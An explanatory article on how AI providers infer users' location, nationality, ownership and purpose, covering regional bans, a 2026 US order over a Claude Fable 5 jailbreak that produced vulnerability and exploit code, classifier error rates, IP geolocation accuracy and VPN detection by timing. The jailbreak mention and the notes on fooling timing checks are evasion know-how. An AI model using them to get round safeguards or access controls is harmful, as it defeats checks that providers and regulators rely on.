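# Inferring where an AI model's users are and what they intend, and the limits of such inference

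## What a provider needs to know about its users, and what it can see

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells or gives away access to it. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both offer browser and phone apps, and both sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Each publishes a list of supported regions, the countries and territories where it permits use of its service, and forbids certain uses regardless of the user's location.

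To apply such rules, a provider needs to know facts about its users that it cannot observe directly. Someone signs up with an email address and a bank card, connects from some network and starts typing. Staff cannot see whether this person is in a permitted country, whether a company in a barred country is behind the account, or whether a question about a software flaw comes from an engineer who wants to repair it or someone who plans to exploit it. They have to infer the probable answer from indirect signs, and they are sometimes wrong.

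### Five separate facts

The word "jurisdiction" tends to cover four facts about a user: physical location (where the person is at the moment of the request), residence (where the person ordinarily lives), nationality and, if the customer is an organisation, who owns or controls it. "Intent" refers to a fifth fact, purpose, which is what the user wants the model's output for. A rule can depend on any of the five, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

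Suppose a consultant from Lyon who pays for ChatGPT spends a week in Shanghai. Her nationality, home and employer are still French, but she may be unable to log in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that this can happen to people who opened accounts in a supported country and are travelling in an unsupported one. She may still see the unsupported-country error after she returns to Lyon, most likely because of a leftover record of the trip. OpenAI suggests clearing the browser's cache and cookies (files that a website leaves on the device) or trying another browser.

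An emigrant can live in a supported region while holding a passport from an unsupported one. Anthropic does not support Russia, but it has told customers that its Claude.ai app is available only to people physically located in a supported region. Under that rule, a software developer with a Russian passport who has lived in Berlin for five years qualifies. People in a similar position have nonetheless reported losing access. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), described users who had shown a Chinese passport in an identity check. One was approved on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others passed the same kind of check and kept using Claude. These are users' own accounts, and Anthropic had published no totals, so it is unclear whether the passport was the reason.

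A firm can be registered in Singapore and staffed entirely by Singaporeans, yet have a company in Hangzhou as its majority shareholder. Everyone in the firm would pass a check on location, residence and nationality, but the firm would fail a rule about ownership, and nothing about its staff or internet connection would reveal who owns it. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, noted that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore serve to get around controls and acquire US technology.

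Users' purposes vary independently of their location and citizenship. A student in Tehran may want help with calculus, and a citizen and resident of a supported country may want help breaking into a hospital's network.

### The rules that make these facts matter

OpenAI's regional rule depends mostly on where the user is. OpenAI lists only the countries where it supports its API, so any place missing from the list is unsupported. The list omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, but includes Afghanistan, Sudan and Yemen. Ukraine appears "with certain exceptions", which probably means the occupied territories that US sanctions have targeted. OpenAI may block or suspend accounts that use the service from an unlisted place or offer access to it there. It also blocks customers whose payment method comes from an unlisted place, so the developer in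 Berlin could be blocked if she still used a bank card from home.

Anthropic also restricted access by location, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that firms from barred countries kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a jurisdiction. Anthropic reasons that a government such as China's can legally compel companies under its control to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, and that a subsidiary's managers could do little to resist even if they wanted to. It also worried that such firms would use Claude for distillation, which means training one model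 on the outputs of a stronger one.

The rule is hard to apply because someone has to trace shareholders. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Luxembourg, which in turn owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives a Chinese share of only 36%, but the Chinese company still controls the Singapore firm because it has a majority stake at each link. Anthropic's broader wording about control would seem to cover this case even though 36% is less than half. Company registers can help establish this kind of ownership where they are public and up to date, but the address of a laptop in Singapore can't.

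Anthropic restated its regional rule in a policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) sums it up as a bar on three groups:

- anyone who is physically in an unsupported region;
- businesses with their registration in such a region, together with everyone they employ, wherever those employees work;
- businesses that owners from such regions control through a stake of their own or through other companies.

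The Berlin developer is therefore eligible if she works for a German firm but not if she works remotely for a firm in Moscow, even though her desk and internet connection are the same in both cases.

News outlets disagreed about how much of this was new. The Russian business daily Kommersant, in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), described the update as a tightening that mainly changed the rules on corporate control. Meduza compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's country list and found them identical. Anthropic called the update a clarification, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Meduza has the stronger case, since the ownership rule dated from the previous year. Kommersant also reports that the restrictions cover Anthropic's own apps, the API, and models that customers get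 through cloud platforms and resellers. A reseller is a business that holds accounts with a provider and passes on access to its own customers, often without permission.

It is unclear whether the ownership ban applies to emigrants' companies. EconoTimes describes a ban on businesses in which people or organisations *in* an unsupported region hold a majority or have control, while Meduza writes of owners *from* such regions. If the developer in Berlin founded a company and owned all of it, the company could use Claude if the ban depends on where she lives, but not if it depends on where she is from.

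Providers based in the United States must follow US law as well as their own rules. The Treasury Department administers sanctions, which prohibit most dealings with certain territories, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and with named people and companies anywhere in the world. Sanctions also cover firms in which the named parties own half or more. The Commerce Department administers the main export controls on commercial technology, which restrict sending particular goods, software and know-how abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's country. Whether a provider may serve a customer can therefore depend on who owns a company or on a person's nationality. Until June 2026, nationality had made little practical difference for AI models on general sale.

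### The order of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general sale with heavy safeguards. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known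 use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Before complying, Anthropic objected that weaker models on public sale could do the same. It also argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the government should block models only through a transparent process set out in statute.

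After a US government order, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, Americans included, and left its other models running. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as the digital-policy project CADE noted in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did this because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

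For a partial block, Anthropic could have estimated the country of each connection and cut off those outside the United States. But foreign nationals living in the United States, whom the order expressly covered, would have kept their access, and Americans abroad, whom it did not cover, would have lost theirs. Payment data is also an unreliable guide to nationality, since a Brazilian student in Boston can have a card from a Boston bank. Apart from passports, very little that a chatbot company collects shows nationality. Anthropic had begun asking some users for identity documents in April, but not its customers in general.

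Business customers made it harder to determine users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that their foreign employees and contractors might reach the two models indirectly, through sales platforms, coding tools or autonomous agents that call the API in the background. So even if Anthropic had verified every account holder's passport, it would not have known the nationality of the people whose requests came through those accounts.

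Outside reaction was sharp, and much of it was about politics. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, who found it baffling that a government willing to export advanced AI chips to China wanted to keep the best models from Britain. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

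On 26 June the government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide. Nobody had found a way to check nationality in the meantime, but Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated system that sorts requests, connections or accounts into categories such as allowed and suspect. The new classifier blocks requests using the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, whoever sends them. Anthropic accepted that it would also block more coding requests that were harmless.

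### What the provider sees

Besides documents, a provider has five kinds of evidence about a customer who deals with it directly. The last column of the table shows what remains of each when the customer comes through an unauthorised reseller.

| Kind of sign | On direct access | Fact it bears on most | Through an unauthorised reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | IP address, travel time of signals | Location | The reseller's server |
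| Client software | Browser or app, language and time-zone settings, cookies | Location, residence | The reseller's software |
| Account and payment | Email, phone number, billing address, country of the card | Residence, sometimes ownership | The reseller's accounts and cards |
| Timing | Hours of activity, number and rhythm of requests | Location, and whether one person or many are at work | Traffic from many customers, mixed together |
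| Content | Language, subject, files and code in the requests | Purpose | Mostly intact |

An IP address is the number that identifies the network connection a request comes from. It is the easiest sign of a user's location for a provider to get, because every request has one, but it is also easy to change. A VPN routes a user's traffic through its own server, so websites see the server's address instead of the user's. VPNs are one kind of proxy, the general term for any intermediary that forwards traffic under its own address. If someone in St Petersburg connects through a VPN server in Amsterdam, the provider sees a Dutch address. It also sees one when a Dutch accountant connects through a VPN that their employer requires for all office work, so using a VPN proves little by itself.

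Payment details have a similar weakness. When a card fails, Anthropic tells the customer to make sure that the billing address matches the card's country of origin. A mismatch is a reason for suspicion, but a match doesn't show where the user is, because they could be using a friend's card and billing address.

The table has no entry for nationality, and its only hints of ownership are the name on an invoice or the domain of an email address. The content of users' messages could in principle reveal anything, since people write about their employers, their plans and the weather outside. But to use that content, a provider must keep it and read it, or have software read it. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that the change had real downsides for its relationships with customers.

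### What cloud platforms and resellers take away

Many customers never deal with the model's maker. Microsoft, for example, sells access to Claude on its Azure cloud. It says pay-as-you-go access is open to customers whose billing account belongs to a country where the model's maker has made the offer available. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that means every country in a group that Microsoft manages, except Belarus and Russia. Microsoft adds that Anthropic's own regional policy may also apply. A company could hold its account in Frankfurt while the developers who use it work in another country, and Microsoft, which runs the platform and the billing, would be better placed than Anthropic to notice.

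Anthropic's rules cover more people than it can observe directly. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of any product that integrates Claude. Its commercial terms also require business customers and their users to follow the regional policy. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on Claude, its customers are bound by rules that most of them have never read. Anthropic receives their requests from the travel company's server and depends on the company to know who they are.

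A provider has nobody to depend on when a reseller is unauthorised. DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) describes how users of such resellers in China typically share one API key, the secret code that identifies a paying account, so OpenAI sees a single caller. When one of those users does something harmful, OpenAI can act only against the whole key, and the law-abiding users lose access too. Huxiu, which carried the same article under the same title (2026), reported that some resellers draw on pools of cheap accounts and sell access at 5% to 30% of the official price. At those prices legitimate customers also have a motive to use resellers, so reseller traffic doesn't prove that anyone is hiding from a regional ban.

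OpenAI responded by bringing some intermediaries under its rules. *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that from 20 November 2026 a business that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models needs OpenAI's review and approval, while an app that only uses a model for its own features does not. Approved intermediaries must keep safeguards equivalent to OpenAI's, investigate suspected violations, and coordinate enforcement so that a user banned from one platform cannot move to another. They can also attach an identifier to each request that distinguishes end users without naming them. This lets OpenAI act against an abusive user without affecting the others, but it doesn't show which country any of them is in.

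This works only if the intermediary itself knows something about its customers. Huxiu gives the example of b.ai, a reseller founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which passed two million users within half a year. Its customers log in with a blockchain account and can pay anonymously, so it has no billing address to check and little other information to investigate them with. Huxiu predicts that b.ai will have to rebuild its service or give up OpenAI's models.

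### Counting the mistakes

No single sign settles any of the five facts, so providers combine several signs in a classifier and act on the result. The classifier can flag a legitimate case (a false positive) or miss a case it should have flagged (a false negative).

Suppose a provider has 1,000 business accounts and, unknown to it, people in unsupported regions control 100 of them. The base rate, the share of all cases that are of the kind the provider is looking for, is 10%. The provider's classifier flags 200 accounts. Of these, 80 are among the 100 barred accounts, and the other 120 are false positives, which belong to legitimate customers. The 20 barred accounts it misses are false negatives. Precision, the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Most of the flagged accounts are therefore legitimate, even though the classifier found 80% of the barred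 accounts and correctly left 780 of the 900 legitimate ones unflagged.

A provider can trade one kind of error for the other by making its classifier more or less sensitive. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to make its cybersecurity classifiers more sensitive. Finding software vulnerabilities can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and the text of a request often looks the same in either case. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block ambiguous requests, along with a margin of requests it knew were probably harmless. It made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

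How much a false positive harms a user depends on what the provider does next. When the classifier stops a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A regional check can wrongly lock a customer out of the whole account, and if clearing cookies does not help, OpenAI advises contacting support to cancel the subscription.

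## Estimating a location from an IP address

Most location checks start with IP geolocation, which estimates a place from an IP address. The address contains no place name or coordinates, and its holder can start using it in another city or sell it to a company on another continent. Firms such as MaxMind, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP therefore compile databases that assign one location to each block of neighbouring addresses. A website looks up a visitor's address in one of these databases and gets back a country, usually a region and city, and sometimes coordinates.

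### Where the databases get their information

The database firms keep their exact methods secret, but they mainly use address registries, location lists that network operators publish, and measurements of how long machines take to reply.

Registries record who holds each block of IP addresses. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority gives large blocks to five regional registries, each serving an area about the size of a continent, and these pass smaller blocks to internet service providers and other organisations. Each regional registry runs a public directory, called WHOIS, with the holder's name and usually a country or postal address. The holder's office may be far from the machines that use the addresses. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) gives the example of a company in the Americas that obtains addresses from the European registry and uses them in an Asian data centre.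 The paper measured where blocks were in use and found that over 98% matched the registry's records. But it only tested whole regions, so a block that had moved from Warsaw to Moscow would still match, because the same registry serves both cities. Africa was the outlier, with organisations based elsewhere holding almost 15% of the older-style (IPv4) blocks in the African registry's records.

Location records also go out of date. Address blocks often change owners, and when an Asian internet provider sells one to a European provider, some databases may keep placing its addresses in Asia for weeks or months, according to *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026), which summarises a December 2025 meeting of network engineers.

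Network operators can correct such errors by publishing a geofeed, a file that lists their address blocks and the location of each. An operator should know where it uses its addresses, so a carefully maintained geofeed ought to be more accurate than an outsider's guess, but many are not carefully maintained. Gasser and Beverly (2026), in *Geoflaw*, collected every geofeed they could find each week from August to November 2026. By the end there were more than 5,000, covering 1.6 million blocks. In any given week 12–20% of the links failed, and about a fifth of the working ones led to a file that broke the format's rules. The standard allows operators to sign a geofeed cryptographically to show that it came from the holder of the addresses, but none of the files were signed.

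Few geofeeds contradict each other. Gasser and Beverly found conflicting locations for about 3,800 blocks, or 0.2% of the total, though a conflict can only appear if a block is in more than one geofeed. In one case, one geofeed placed a block in Singapore and another placed it in Sydney. The Sydney geofeed also had a garbled line that seemed to place the same block in Hong Kong. Software should discard a garbled line, but if a database kept it, OpenAI, which does not support Hong Kong, could turn away customers in Singapore. Conflicts were more common for Russia, where they affected 14% of the blocks in more than one geofeed, and over half of those conflicts were about the country.

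### What a reply time can prove

Database firms can also measure. They send a signal from a machine whose location they know to the address in question and record the round-trip time, the time between sending the signal and receiving the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 204 km per millisecond, and no reply can travel faster than that. The signal has to go there and back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* satisfies

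*d* ≤ 204 × *t* / 2 km, or roughly 100 km for each millisecond of round trip.

A machine that replies to a probe in 20 ms is within about 2,000 km of the machine that sent it. If a network operator lists a block of addresses in Singapore, but a machine in Moscow gets a reply from the block in 20 ms, the listing must be false, even if the registry or geofeed agrees with it. Singapore is about 8,400 km from Moscow, so a reply from there would take at least 82 ms.

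A slow reply gives very little information about where a machine is, because the round-trip time includes waiting in queues, processing at each router and any detour the cables take. A machine in the next street could take 150 ms to answer, but by the formula, a 150 ms reply could come from anywhere within 15,300 km, or about 87% of the Earth's surface. Measurement can therefore rule places out, but it can confirm a place only when the reply is very fast. Even a 4 ms reply to a machine in Frankfurt leaves Amsterdam, Brussels and Zurich as possibilities. Firms narrow the area by measuring from many places at once and keeping only the region where all the circles overlap. IPinfo has more than 1,300 servers for this purpose.

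The bound also depends on the other machine replying honestly. *Internet Location Verification* (Abdou, 2015) showed that a client can lengthen the measured delay, and in some cases shorten it, and that a client with full control over the delays could choose fairly accurately which location the method returned. So timing is good at catching a stale record or careless geofeed, but weaker against someone who expects the test.

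*RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) used the bound to check four databases against 2.3 billion measurements from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. Depending on the database, 94–99% of country estimates for IPv4 addresses were physically possible on 30 June 2026, as were 81–89% of those for the newer IPv6 addresses. These figures are roughly an upper limit on accuracy, because a wrong estimate passes whenever the replies are too slow to exclude it. Marques and Gasser both work for IPinfo, whose database ranked first.

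### Accuracy by country, region and city

Testing accuracy directly requires addresses with known locations, and the results depend heavily on which addresses the researchers choose. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) combined RIPE Atlas devices, whose owners report their coordinates, with computers in schools that the UNICEF Giga project had mapped, giving 37,302 observations in 175 countries. All four databases they tested named the wrong country in under 1% of cases.

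The databases were much less accurate within countries. The median error was between 3 and 16 km on fixed connections and between 179 and 207 km on mobile networks. IP2Location's commercial and free versions had the same mobile error. Nabi and colleagues attribute much of the error on mobile networks to the size of the address blocks. A database gives every address in a block the same location, but about 70% of mobile blocks had users more than 100 km apart, so a single location was bound to be wrong for many of them. MaxMind publishes an "accuracy radius" with each estimate, which should warn customers of large errors, but the true location lay outside the radius 51% of the time.

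Servers in data centres are harder to locate. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) compared the databases with the advertised locations of public test servers, which network companies run so that outsiders can check their connections. The table shows the share of about 2,750 IPv4 addresses that each database located correctly, using the paid version where they tested both free and paid versions.

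| Database | Right country | Right region | Right city |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPinfo | 95.7% | 84.7% | 78.3% |
| DB-IP | 64.7% | 42.7% | 30.4% |
| MaxMind | 58.7% | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| IP2Location | 56.3% | 33.4% | 27.4% |

IPinfo's lead may be overstated. Leung and Gasser work at IPinfo, and they dropped servers whose advertised location conflicted with the company's own timing measurements, so the remaining test set already agreed with part of IPinfo's evidence. In the study by Nabi and colleagues at Virginia Tech, IP2Location had the smallest error on fixed connections.

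The wrong-country rate was under 1% in the first study and over 35% in the second mostly because the first looked at homes or schools and the second at data centres. AI providers deal with both, since some people use ChatGPT at home and some business customers send requests from rented servers. A wrong country matters only if the provider supports one of the two countries and not the other. Nabi and colleagues found German addresses that a database had placed in France, which would make no difference to a provider that serves both.

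Geolocation databases did worse in older tests. Daniela Ganelin's 2019 MIT thesis, *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias*, quotes a 2011 study that compared databases with a large European internet provider's records. It concluded that the databases could be described as accurate for countries "but certainly not city-level". That is still mostly true for mobile networks and data centres.

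### Errors and local wealth

Ganelin also tested whether the errors fall evenly on rich and poor areas. For about 76,000 US users of Harvard and MIT online courses, she compared the ZIP code (US postal district) that MaxMind gave with the one in the user's mailing address. The two codes matched for 18% of users, half the rate MaxMind advertised.

The chance of an exact match was nearly the same in prosperous and distressed areas, but large errors were larger for people from distressed areas, and MaxMind tended to place people in richer areas than their own. It put 59% of users from the most prosperous fifth of ZIP codes in a similarly prosperous one, but only 38% of users from the most distressed fifth in a similarly distressed one. Some of these apparent errors may be correct locations, since students may give their parents' address and take the course on campus. Ganelin suspected that richer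 areas have better internet infrastructure and that database firms have more commercial reason to locate users there accurately.

The pattern is similar worldwide. Nabi and colleagues counted an estimate as a failure if it was more than 100 km off. Depending on the database, 9–20% of estimates failed in Europe, 53–61% in Asia and 66–72% in Africa. Yet Asia had the fewest estimates in the wrong country, because most errors there were large but stayed within the right one. This bias therefore matters little to a provider that only needs to know the country, and more to someone enforcing a rule that applies to one province.

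### Many people behind one address

IPv4 allows only about four billion addresses, too few for everyone online. Mobile operators and many other internet providers therefore connect large numbers of subscribers through a gateway that gives them all the same public address. Engineers call this carrier-grade NAT (network address translation).

*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) identifies such addresses using the logs of a company that delivers web content from some 350,000 servers. One household's traffic comes in bursts with gaps between them, but when hundreds of households share an address, their combined traffic rises and falls smoothly each day. Hsu and colleagues counted hourly requests from each address and marked an address as massively shared if its traffic had a strong 24-hour rhythm and a combination of just three simple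 waves could reproduce most of the pattern. In a trial with one US internet provider, combined traffic consistently met their smoothness threshold once it came from about 75 subscribers.

They found that under 2% of active IPv4 addresses carried over 40% of the traffic, and that the share was growing. A large part of an AI model provider's users therefore probably arrive from shared addresses that reveal little about any one of them. Blocking such an address because of one abusive user may cut off hundreds of others. The location is also less precise, since the subscribers behind a gateway may be spread over a wide area. The accuracy figures from Nabi and colleagues largely leave this problem out, because they discarded any address that appeared at more than one school during the month.

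### Why a state border is harder than a national one

New Jersey has allowed online casino games since 2013, but only for players physically in the state. Jersey City is about a mile (1.6 km) across the Hudson River from Manhattan, so the typical error of 3–16 km in locating a home connection by its IP address can put a player in the wrong state. For a phone, the error is near 180 km, which could place someone in Jersey City as far away as Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, or Hartford, Connecticut. Licensed casinos therefore also check the location the device reports.

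The same 180 km error rarely crosses a national border, probably because mobile operators tend to hold national licences and send domestic traffic through gateways in the same country. State lines don't shape networks in this way. State-level data is also poorer: invalid region codes were the most common format error that Gasser and Beverly found in geofeeds. When a database knows only the country, it may return the country's geographical centre. Iyengar and colleagues mention a Kansas farm that became the listed location of millions of addresses. A website that read the state from such an entry would apply Kansas law to people all over the country. Country estimates can be unreliable too, mainly near borders, where phones may appear to jump back and forth between the two countries.

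OpenAI offers its services in only part of Ukraine, which creates this kind of difficult border, and errors there can be expensive. Willkie's *U.S. broker-dealer reaches $11.8 million settlement with OFAC* (2025) lists Crimea alongside Iran, Cuba and Syria among the places where Interactive Brokers allegedly served customers in breach of US sanctions.

### What US regulators expect

Settlements between companies and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions, show how OFAC expects companies to treat location data. Most of these companies were payment and trading firms, but the same sanctions bind US-based AI providers. Because the cases were settled, no court tested OFAC's view.

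The law firm DLA Piper (2022) described a case in which OFAC accepted that contracts requiring customers to obey sanctions can reduce risk, but said that a company may still need other controls, including tools that block users by location. An AI provider whose terms forbid use from Iran could expect the same answer if it never checked where its users were.

OFAC has been particularly critical of firms that already had evidence of where their users were. daVinci Payments had checked the information its customers gave but not the IP addresses they connected from. JD Supra's *daVinci Payments Settlement with OFAC* explains that OFAC counted it against the firm that it knew, or had reason to know, of IP addresses and email address endings that pointed to sanctioned places. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$7.6 Million Penalty Shows Sanctions Dangers for Emerging Technology Companies* describes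 a start-up that had reason to know where its users were from their physical addresses and IP data. The cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, which did not screen its users, paid $750,000 over 17,183 apparent violations involving users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, according to DLA Piper (2026).

In each of these cases, OFAC faulted the firm for not checking locations, not for slight errors in its database. Providers therefore have a strong reason to run every connection through a geolocation database, even though they know some results will be wrong.

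### The last machine, not the person

The brokerage TradeStation checked its users' locations, but both of its layers of location blocking failed. An employee switched one off and forgot to turn it back on. The other sat behind the company's own software, so it checked the address of that software's server instead of the users' addresses, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Because the server was in the United States, every user appeared to be there too.

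TradeStation's problem was a bug, but IP geolocation has the same limit even when it works correctly, because it locates the last machine that forwarded the traffic. Iyengar and colleagues note that a database entry may refer to the user, the point where traffic leaves a network, a piece of equipment or the network's legal jurisdiction, and that geofeeds provide no way to specify which. The distance between the user and the estimated location is usually small for a home connection, but it can be thousands of kilometres for a phone abroad, because mobile operators commonly send a roaming customer's data through a gateway in the customer's home country. If the consultant from Lyon opens ChatGPT in Shanghai, she may appear to be in France when using her French SIM card but would appear to be in China on the hotel's Wi-Fi.

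Even a perfect database would return Amsterdam for the VPN user in St Petersburg, and timing measurements would confirm it, because the VPN server that responds to them is there. To learn that this location is irrelevant, the provider has to recognise that the server is an intermediary.

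## Detecting VPNs and proxies

Websites mostly detect VPNs and proxies by checking the visitor's IP address against a list of known VPN and proxy addresses. If the address is not listed, a website can still measure the connection for signs of one, because the extra machine usually changes how long replies take and how the data flows.

### Lists of known addresses

Companies such as MaxMind, SEON and IPQualityScore sell lists of IP addresses that VPNs and other proxies use. In *SNITCH* (2025), Schwartz, Manor and Otung explain that such lists draw on reports of abuse, traffic captured at major junctions of the internet, and scans for the default settings of VPN software. Registry records also show which blocks of addresses belong to hosting companies. People rarely browse from a data centre, so an address there suggests that a server is forwarding someone else's traffic. This inference works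 for the ChatGPT app but not for an API, because many legitimate API customers send requests from rented servers.

Checking an address against a list of known VPNs and proxies is fast, and the visitor doesn't notice it. Schwartz and colleagues put the accuracy of these lists at up to 95–99%, apparently on the word of the companies that sell them. But a list contains only addresses its compilers have already found, so it will almost certainly miss a VPN newly set up on a rented server or a stranger's hacked router. Well-known VPN services are the easiest to list, and Schwartz and colleagues point out that their use tends to be benign. A provider that relies on lists will therefore flag many people who want privacy on hotel Wi-Fi and miss a careful operation that runs its own servers.

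Like location databases, reputation lists can lag behind when an address changes hands, so a family can be listed because someone else's proxy was using their address last month. On a network where hundreds of subscribers share an address, one phone running a proxy app can get all of them listed. Some listings are accurate but the VPN use is harmless, as with a Dutch accountant whose employer requires a VPN.

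Ramesh, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *CalcuLatency*, also object to the lists on privacy grounds, because large platforms build them by monitoring their own users' traffic. They wanted a test that needed only a few timings.

### A gap between two reply times

An internet connection works in layers. The network layer delivers packets of data to an address. The transport layer, usually a protocol called TCP, tracks which packets have arrived. The application layer carries the content that the two programs exchange, such as a web page or a chat message. When someone connects directly, the same device replies at every layer, so the round-trip times are nearly equal. When someone uses a VPN, the VPN server replies to a network-layer probe, but only the user's browser can reply at the application layer.

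Ramesh and colleagues illustrate this with a user in India who connects to a website in the United States through a VPN server in Canada. The website's server sends a small message that the browser must return, and the round trip takes 250 ms because the message travels through Canada to India and back. The server also pings the address it sees and gets a reply from Canada in 35 ms. The 215 ms difference is far too large for a direct connection.

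The gap reveals the VPN but not the user's country. At roughly 100 km per millisecond of round trip, 215 ms is enough time to reach any place on Earth from the Canadian server, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

For one of its four timings, CalcuLatency sends the browser 100 messages and keeps the fastest reply, which filters out momentary delays. Each message contains a fresh random number that the browser must return, so a dishonest user can't reply before the message arrives, and replying late only widens the gap between this timing and the others. The system also times the opening exchange of the TCP connection. Many proxies complete that exchange themselves, so it is much faster than the browser's reply. Most VPNs pass it through to the user's device, so the two times match and only a network-layer probe will expose the VPN.

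The network-layer probe is the hardest of the four to get right, because many machines ignore pings. When Ramesh and colleagues pinged a million random addresses, only 10.5% replied, compared with 75% of 492 addresses at or next to known VPN servers. They therefore added a fallback that sends probes through the connection the user has already opened and times the reply from the most distant router they reach. In a check against 2,350 RIPE Atlas devices, 80% of the fallback's readings were within 18 ms of the correct time, but on cable connections the worst 5% were off by more than 111 ms.

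### How often the gap test errs

Ramesh and colleagues treated any gap larger than 50 ms as a sign of a distant VPN or proxy. They first tested this threshold on a controlled testbed, with team members connecting from 15 home and mobile networks in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and India, both directly and through ten commercial VPNs and some proxies of their own. They then recruited volunteers on Twitter, who connected from 37 countries and reported whether they were using a VPN.

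| | Testbed | Volunteers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connections | 49 | 161 | 210 |
| False positives | 1 | 1 | 2 (0.95%) |
| VPN or proxy connections | 842 | 122 | 964 |
| Gap above 50 ms | 750 (89.1%) | 78 (63.9%) | 828 (85.9%) |
| Gap below 50 ms | 92 | 44 | 136 (14.1%) |
| … server within 650 miles (1,050 km) of the user | 56 | 34 | 90 |
| … server not where the VPN company advertised it | 17 | 0 | 17 |
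| … volunteer wrongly reported a VPN | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| … no such explanation | 19 | 9 | 28 (2.9%) |

The paper's headline false-negative rate of 2.9% comes from the bottom row, 28 missed connections out of 964. Ramesh and colleagues left out another 108 missed connections because they designed the test to find distant VPNs, and in most of those cases the server was close to the user. But they kept the 108 in the total. Removing them gives 28 out of 856, or 3.3%. For a provider that wants to know whether a user has any VPN at all, the rate is 136 out of 964, or 14.1%.

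The volunteers' result is much worse than the testbed's, probably because the researchers picked servers around the world while many volunteers used one nearby. Either result could be closer to an AI provider's experience, depending on whom it is looking for. People who want to appear to be in another country need a server there, and it is usually far away. But some supported and unsupported regions are neighbours. For example, OpenAI supports Lithuania but not Belarus, and their capitals, Vilnius and Minsk, are about 170 km apart. The timing gap for a connection between them would be a few milliseconds, too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation of a home network.

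The false-positive rate is based on only two errors in a sample of 210, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.4%, a wide range for a service with millions of users. In both errors the fallback probe had failed to get near the user, and one was on an Indian mobile network, which suggests that false positives would mostly affect people whose networks discard probes. Ramesh and colleagues recommend repeating the test in such inconclusive cases, which made up 4% of all their measurements. With those cases excluded, there were no false positives, and 26 of 937 VPN connections went undetected for no clear reason.

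A third connection reported as having no VPN also had a gap above 50 ms, but here the test was right. The address belonged to iCloud Private Relay, an Apple feature that hides a user's address from websites. The researchers concluded that the volunteer had probably forgotten it was on.

### Timing the neighbours instead

CalcuLatency works best when the VPN server, or a router close to it, replies to probes. A VPN company can turn those replies off. SNITCH avoids this problem by never contacting the VPN server. It looks up the location of the visitor's address in a geolocation database, finds up to three RIPE Atlas devices within 200 km of that location, and pings them. If the visitor's connection takes much longer to reply than these devices do, the visitor is probably farther away than the listed location.

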